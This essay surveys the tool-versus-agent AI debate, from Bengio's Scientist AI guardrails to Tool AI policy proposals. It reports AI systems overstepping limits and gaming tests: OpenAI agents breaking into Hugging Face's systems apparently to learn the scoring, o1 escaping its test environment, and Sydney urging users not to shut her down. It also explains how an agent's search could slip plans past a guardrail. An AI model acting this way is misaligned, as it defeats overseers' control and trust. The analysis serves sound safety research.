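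But the network may have learned things that it cannot put into words, so the explanation may leave out something important. Researchers call the problem of extracting such knowledge *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), and Bengio and colleagues say they have solved only part of it. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that people could still trust the system's confident answers, because they might omit some of what the system had learned but would not misrepresent it.

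### Self-confirming predictions

The main remedy in Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This is essentially Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle, and the paper cites them. Bengio and colleagues add a second copy of the system to judge whether releasing the answer would do harm. They also suggest not mentioning the AI system in the question, so that it has less chance to work out its own situation.

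In the 2026 design, by contrast, developers train the predictor to forecast the effects of publishing each possible answer, and the scaffold looks for one that would still be accurate after publication. For the bank whose depositors panic when they read warnings, the only such answer was a 50% chance of a run, compared with 10% if nobody published a forecast. The guardrail would compare the odds of harm with publication (1 to 1) and without it (1 to 9), so publication raises the odds ninefold. If the operators allow the odds to double at most, the system will withhold its answer.

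Some questions have more than one accurate answer. Suppose depositors ignore any forecast below 50%, leaving the risk at 10%, but panic at anything higher, which raises it to 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be accurate. An oracle with a hidden aim could pick whichever served that aim. In the 2026 design, the scaffold chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect, such as a preference for the safer outcome.

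This is an improvement on 2012 because it moves the choice out of the network and into code that people can read. But it requires a predictor that models how its own answers change the world, which Ngo listed as one of the traits of an agent. If training left such a predictor with a hidden preference, it would be better equipped to act on that preference than one that didn't model its own influence.

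### Harmful plans and the people who ask for them

Bostrom objected that a powerful search can find a harmful plan even if the program has no goals. Bengio and colleagues concede much of this, writing that asking Scientist AI for plans could bring back the dangers of an agent, because looking for plans that are likely to succeed is similar to maximising a reward. They propose checking each plan with the guardrail and refusing requests whose conditions are contradictory or extremely improbable.

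In the earlier example, a search reduced the city's recorded deaths by sending dying patients to hospitals outside the city limits. A guardrail that evaluates several readings of "fewer deaths" might identify that the mayor probably meant deaths anywhere. Such a guardrail offers more protection than Bostrom's engineers had when they looked through 4,000 small changes by themselves.

However, an agent's search can also find harmful plans that the guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the guardrail approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If an agent submits 5,000 different harmful plans, about five will pass. The designers also have to define harm. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a definition able to withstand this kind of search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis,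 but an agent's search would find the gaps in the guardrail.

Tallinn had a different worry about search, that a machine might do damage while still working out its answer. The 2026 design handles this better because the predictor only calculates probabilities, and separate code handles any search or tool use. The decisions about what to investigate next are therefore in this scaffold, where people can at least read them.

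The reply about users is the least original. The 2025 paper describes someone repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do, carrying out the answers and feeding the results back in. This is the small "master" program that Tallinn described in 2011. Bengio and colleagues recommend guardrails, security, regulation and international treaties, and say technical measures alone will not be enough.

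LawZero is now designing its own master program, the scaffold, with a guardrail inside it. Someone with a copy of the system could remove the guardrail. Bengio pointed out in another talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that bad actors can simply delete the lines of code that contain a model's safety conditions.

### Would anyone use it instead of an agent?

Gwern had argued that competition would favour agents because people are slow to check a tool's plans. A guardrail weakens this argument because software does the checking. In the earlier traffic example, a guardrail that took 30 seconds could replace the engineer's 10-minute review and cut the total from 10.5 minutes to one, though the city would still wait twice as long as with no check.

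Cost is a bigger problem. Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a cleverer agent could get round it. Developers would have to train a second system at the scale of the first, which LawZero cannot afford. In an interview with *The Guardian* that TRT World reported, Bengio said he wanted to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version. If that takes several years, the leading agents will have become more capable in the meantime.

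Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), which drew on an interview Bengio gave to *Fortune*, reported that he had been desperate three years earlier but was now convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals. He acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents because of the immediate profits and savings.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) makes two arguments against the guardrail. One questions why a Scientist AI that designs experiments would need a second, more powerful one to check them for danger, if the first is as trustworthy as its designers claim. The Scientist AI proposal, also from 2025, contains a good answer, which is that an honest system can still describe a dangerous experiment, just as a truthful oracle can explain how to make a weapon.

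The critics' other, stronger argument rests on mathematical results showing that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful AI system. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this problem by making the guardrail as capable as the agent. The critics reply that people could then use the guardrail to do the work without the untrusted agent, with a similar amount of computing. The 2025 paper's answer is that companies may build agents whatever anyone recommends, so a guardrail would still be useful. This supports adding guardrails to agents that others build, but doesn't give anyone a reason to build an agent.

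*AI and World Models* (2026) questions the proposal from an engineer's point of view. A guardrail has to judge safety again every time the system runs. The paper argues that if Scientist AI is feasible, people could also create an "Engineer AI" that writes software along with a proof that it is safe, and ordinary programs could check the proof before anyone used the software. The mayor could then have the signal program checked thoroughly once, before installation, instead of needing a risk estimate for every change it makes. The proof would still depend on a model of how traffic and people behave, so Engineer AI would share Scientist AI's main difficulty, which is the need for a world model good enough to recognise harm that nobody has seen before.

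## What do the AI systems built since 2012 say about the dispute?

Language models became very general while mostly answering questions, as Karnofsky had thought possible. Companies then worked hard to turn those models into agents, as his critics Tallinn and Gwern had expected. By 2025 the best-known supporters of tool AI had moved from forecasting it to asking governments to require it.

### Predictions from 2011 to 2016

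In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, West (2023) asked readers of the EA Forum how the old predictions had turned out, in a post titled *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* Karnofsky had made the clearest prediction, writing that a tool AGI was possible and "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

Yudkowsky's reply is harder to judge. He had said that tool AI was not trivial, and not obviously the way people should or would build AGI, but almost any outcome is consistent with saying that something was not obvious. Tallinn and Gwern made the testable predictions against tool AI.

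| Prediction | Who made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Software can become very general without becoming an agent | Karnofsky, 2012 | General ability appears only in systems trained to pursue outcomes |
| AGI will work as a tool by default | Karnofsky, 2012 | Leading developers aim for agents |
| A short loop of code turns a tool into an agent | Tallinn, 2011 | People write such loops and the results stay useless |
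| Agents will outperform and outsell tools | Gwern, 2016 | Buyers still prefer tools after capable agents go on sale |

### Language models up to 2023

From 2020 to 2023, the most general AI systems were language models that waited for a question and replied in text. JP Addison, who answered West, thought both sides had been "fairly wrong". He wrote that the tool side had not expected one system to be useful for so many things, and that the other side had expected such a system to be much more of an agent. The lack of agency surprised him, because he would have expected a machine to need agency to become so capable. He moved closer to Karnofsky's view after rereading Karnofsky's post, because it mostly argued that AI need not be an agent.

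The complaint about the tool side is a little unfair to Karnofsky, who proposed a *general* tool. It applies better to Drexler, who expected many limited services.

Other readers doubted that the chatbots were so passive. Habryka pointed out that chatbots predict text written by people, who pursue goals, and that Sydney, the character played by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, had tried to persuade users not to shut her down. Addison replied that GPT-4 was agentic compared with a rock, but that testers at ARC Evals had to coax it into showing even rudimentary agency. Both observations make sense if the network is distinct from the character. Sydney pleaded as if she had a goal, but the network that produced her was still bad at pursuing any goal through a long task.

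Gwern warned in 2021 that GPT-3 and similar models made the line between tool and agent "very slippery". A network that learns from text about people can learn to imitate agents without anyone intending it. He compared agency to a security hole in software, which is there by default and takes effort to prevent. GPT-4 had to be coaxed into acting as an agent, which suggests that the agency it had by default was weak, at least at first.

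Language models also weakened one old argument that it is hard to give a machine a safe instruction. MIRI's Nate Soares had illustrated the difficulty with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. After a few buckets, the broom may be 99% sure the cauldron is full. Another bucket might make it 99.9% sure, so it keeps pouring and floods the room.

Under the LessWrong copy of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one commenter asked whether anyone still doubted that a robot run by a language model would fill the cauldron and stop. Another suggested that PaLM-SayCan, a Google project that connected a language model to a robot, was already an early example. A third said that getting such a system to do what you intend seemed, with some caveats, about as hard as stating your intent in plain English.

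Yudkowsky had listed four parts of a planning oracle that nobody had explained how to build, and one of them was understanding the user's wishes. Language models supply much of that part, which is real progress for Karnofsky's side. But nobody had given the chatbots a formula to maximise, as the broom had, so their sensible behaviour doesn't refute the argument about machines that have one. The commenter who brought up the cauldron accepted that power-seeking and deception were still valid concerns.

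### From chatbots to agents

Tallinn's loop soon appeared in Auto-GPT, a program released in March 2023 that had GPT-4 choose a step, carry it out, look at the result and choose the next. RobertM, another of West's commenters, noted that it hardly mattered whether a lab gave its model a way to act, because people on the internet would add one.

But the early loops made poor agents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and grew out of ARC Evals, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March, a correction in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude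 Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

With longer horizons, a person has to step in less often. To have GPT-4 do a job as long as Opus 4.5's horizon, someone would have to split it into roughly 70 to 90 pieces, check each one and redo about half. Opus 4.5 could attempt the whole job at once, though it would also fail about half the time. Once a model can work alone for that long, a person who insists on approving every step causes most of the delay, as Gwern argued.

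Karnofsky had hesitated to call the conversion trivial, and his caution proved reasonable. Writing the loop was easy, but it took years to get a model that could use it well. Developers produced such models by training them for long tasks, which involves much more than changing "report" to "execute".

Most of the shift from tools to agents in products came late. Aguirre (2025) wrote in *Keep the Future Human* that March that autonomy still lagged behind other abilities, but that companies were informally calling 2025 the "year of the agent". A video by 80,000 Hours that summer described most products on sale as tool AI, doing the same kind of job as Google Maps or a calculator. It dated the first public agents from OpenAI and Anthropic to May 2025, leaving out earlier previews.

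In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, published in October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) wrote that the company's newest model was excellent at long agentic work and that its signs of situational awareness had jumped. It sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool, he wrote. Self-awareness, planning and flexibility, three of the six traits into which Ngo had divided agency, have all become stronger in these systems. There is much less evidence about whether any model cares about distant outcomes, the trait that would make it resemble a sovereign more than a genie.

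Companies have adopted agents, though more slowly than the technology has developed. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of respondents reported any effect of AI on operating profit. So large companies increasingly want agents, as Gwern predicted, but the survey doesn't show that agents earn them more than tools would. Showing that would require a comparison between similar firms, and some of what firms call agents may be chatbots with a search function.

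Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, start from the premise that agency gives AI systems and their users capacities that passive systems lack. Gwern had needed a long essay to argue the same point ten years earlier.

Gwern had found another example, outside commerce, in 2021. Officials had promised that people would always authorise attacks by military drones. Gwern had expected such promises to collapse within years, and he noted that fully autonomous drones had apparently killed people in Libya and that the US Department of Defense had retreated to vaguer principles. But an enemy can exploit any delay in combat, so drones are weak evidence about slower work such as city planning.

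During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's investigation that August, they apparently did so mainly to learn how the test would be scored. This is strong evidence that systems with tools and a task can go far beyond what their operators authorised, but it cannot show whether the same networks would have pursued anything if they could only answer questions.

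### Did developers choose agency?

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares. The supplement's *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives two explanations for the arrival of agents. The first is that laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic, because customers want it and it makes business sense. The second is that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, so engineers could not get docile tools just by wanting them.

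If agents exist mainly because companies decided to sell them, a law could reverse that decision and still leave people with very capable tools. But if they exist mainly because training on hard problems produces agents whatever the developer intends, people can avoid them only by giving up some of the ability to solve hard problems.

The supplement supports the second explanation with two incidents. OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix a broken test, and another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The supplement compares such systems to a screwdriver that can plan its way out of the toolbox, and suggests that they may no longer be just tools.

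In these incidents, models found means that nobody had suggested, but testers had given each model a task and some way to act. The CAPTCHA case also came from the ARC Evals testing of GPT-4 that Addison had cited as a sign of how little agency the model had. A system can take one clever step and still generally lack persistence.

Soares made a more general version of the argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Some people had said that language models turned out not to want much, and asked when those who had expected agents would admit it. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the two facts were more or less the same. A system that completes a long project has to keep finding ways round obstacles, and Soares counts that behaviour as wanting, whatever goes on inside the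 system.

On this definition, METR's figures show models that want things more each year. But Soares himself called the point almost tautological, and the definition leaves out what mattered most in 2012, which was whether a system's aim would outlast the job. A contractor who overcomes every obstacle to finishing a bridge may have no interest in what happens to the city afterwards.

In a reply beneath *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Christiano argued that a system may be good at working out which action would produce the most of X without wanting X. He suggested considering what happens when someone asks the same system about Y.

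The mayor could try this with her traffic planner by asking first for the plan that would prevent the most deaths, and then for the plan that would raise the most money from parking. If the planner only answers questions, its second plan should raise as much money as it can, even if the roads become more dangerous. If it has acquired its own goal of preventing deaths, the parking plan may give up some revenue to save lives without saying so. The test would be hard to apply to a planner that recognised it as a test, but it defines "wants" in a way that researchers can check by experiment. RobertM, by contrast, thought the distinction hardly mattered for safety, because any plan good enough to change the world as intended has to be aimed at something. Such a plan does need an aim, but the planner may take a different one from each person who asks.

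In April 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, told West that he would count himself very wrong if, by April 2028, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without a person or learn as they went, for reasons unrelated to people coordinating to slow things down. Models can already work through long tasks alone, so his prediction has in effect held, whether or not they come to learn as they go.

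Karnofsky's views on the topic have apparently changed as well. Another commenter, Buck, told West that they had changed a lot since 2012. Wiblin has since interviewed Karnofsky as an employee of Anthropic, which sells agents, but his job doesn't show what he now thinks of tool AI.

### Tool AI as a policy

Kokotajlo also wrote in 2023 that the world was not heading towards AI tools by default, and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building agents. Supporters of tool AI reached the same conclusion and began proposing such coordination. A May 2023 post on LessWrong's tool AI page reports that Bengio was arguing for tool AI and a ban on "executive AI".

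The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, took the idea to a much larger audience. At Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, he argued for using tool AI to cure diseases and prevent accidents instead of developing AGI, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). A year later, he called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists could assure its safety and the public accepted it, according to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*. The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) reported that several Nobel laureates and celebrities had just signed a public warning about superintelligence.

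Tegmark and Aguirre define a tool by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre would close the "gates" only to systems that have all three at a high level. Everything else counts as a tool, including narrow systems that act on their own and "passive oracles" that answer questions on any subject. Karnofsky's definition instead depended on how the program worked.

| System | High autonomy | High generality | High intelligence | Aguirre's verdict | Karnofsky's verdict |
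|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding program for auctions | Yes | No | No | Tool | Agent |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes | Tool, with more risk | Agent |
| Oracle that wants its answers to score well | No | Yes | Yes | Tool, with more risk | Not a tool, because it has a wish |
| System that runs a city by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden | Agent |

The new definition is easier to write into a law, because an inspector can check a system's abilities more easily than its goals. But the goal-driven oracle that worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom still meets it. Aguirre does say that systems with two of the properties need major efforts to manage. He also says that being a tool does not make a system safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

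"Engineering the future", the chapter on tools in *Keep The Future Human*, sets two conditions for human control. People should stay at the centre of the work and not delegate important decisions. Where a system does act alone, its makers should guarantee limits on what it can do, stating the guarantee as a probability and justifying that figure. Engineers already publish figures like this for other dangerous machinery.

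Suppose the mayor's signal program is allowed to retime junctions by itself. Its makers could write a small program that blocks any command to turn every light green at once, and prove mathematically that the block always works. Aguirre says people can already do this for short programs and simple properties. It is much harder to prove that the signal program will never adopt a timetable that gets people killed, because somebody first has to describe how drivers and pedestrians behave. Aguirre hopes AI will help write harder proofs, but admits that the plan is very ambitious.

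He also accepts that cures for diseases would take longer with tools alone, although he thinks people would lose surprisingly little overall and could build AGI later if they learned to do it safely. He grants that tools could still help criminals design weapons, put many people out of work and flood public debate with persuasive machines. He says only that society may be able to manage these problems.

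The fullest picture of such a future comes from AI Pathways, a project launched in August 2025 by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts and wrote two scenarios that run to 2035. In the Tool AI scenario, developers improve controllable systems with limited agency and get many of the benefits people expect from AGI. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* says the scenarios are not predictions or endorsements.

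Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred the tool future, at least for the near term. The interviewees included Aguirre himself, so they were not a random sample. Their preference surprised a commenter, because only one of 39 people in his own survey on the EA Forum had voted to ban AI agents, though he acknowledged that his question implied a permanent ban. Someone replying for the project said that the experts saw tools mostly as an interim solution that would let people develop AGI later, when they were better prepared. The two results are compatible if many people like tools and would accept a delay, but do not want to rule out agents permanently.

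### Enforcement and competition

Aguirre mainly proposes to cap the computation used to train and run AI systems. A few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could check compliance through those companies and have limits built into the hardware. The cap would restrain the most powerful systems of every kind, but it would not distinguish a tool from an agent of the same size. Anyone with a permitted oracle could still run it in a loop so that it acts as an agent.

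Aguirre wants developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence to be liable for any harm, even if nobody proves them careless, while developers of more limited systems would get legal protection. This would give companies a reason to stay with tools. It would work less well against a company that would go bankrupt long before paying for a catastrophe, or against a user nobody can trace.

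Published models are a particular difficulty because, as Aguirre acknowledges, people can usually strip the safety measures from a model once they can download it. He therefore favours strong restrictions on what developers may release. Such a tool policy would restrict the researchers and small firms that rely on open models, as well as the companies that want to build AGI. In a later Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Why we should build AI tools, not AI replacements*, he also argued for limits on access and guardrails outside the model.

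The second objection is that a country or company that limits itself to tools will lose to one that does not. Tegmark answered, in a post that the Future of Life Institute quoted in November 2024, that AGI is so uncontrollable that China won't want it either. Aguirre told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people could no more control a true superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors. If they are right, winning the race is worthless, and each government has its own reason to stay out.

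Whether governments build AGI depends on what they believe. Suppose one of them values an AGI it can control at 10 points, an AGI that escapes control at −100, and no AGI at 0. It should build AGI only if it thinks the chance of keeping control is above 91%. Now suppose it expects a rival to succeed first if it doesn't build AGI, and values that outcome at −50. The threshold falls to about 45%, so a government that sees a 50% chance of keeping control would build AGI, although it would have held back if its rival had too.

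After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the attack was a "canary in the coal mine". The programme also reported that more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems. A public failure like this may make a government less confident that it can keep control. To stop fearing that it will come second, the government would also need to be able to check that its rivals had stopped. Inspectors can use the chip supply to count computation, but not to see whether anyone has put a permitted model in a loop.
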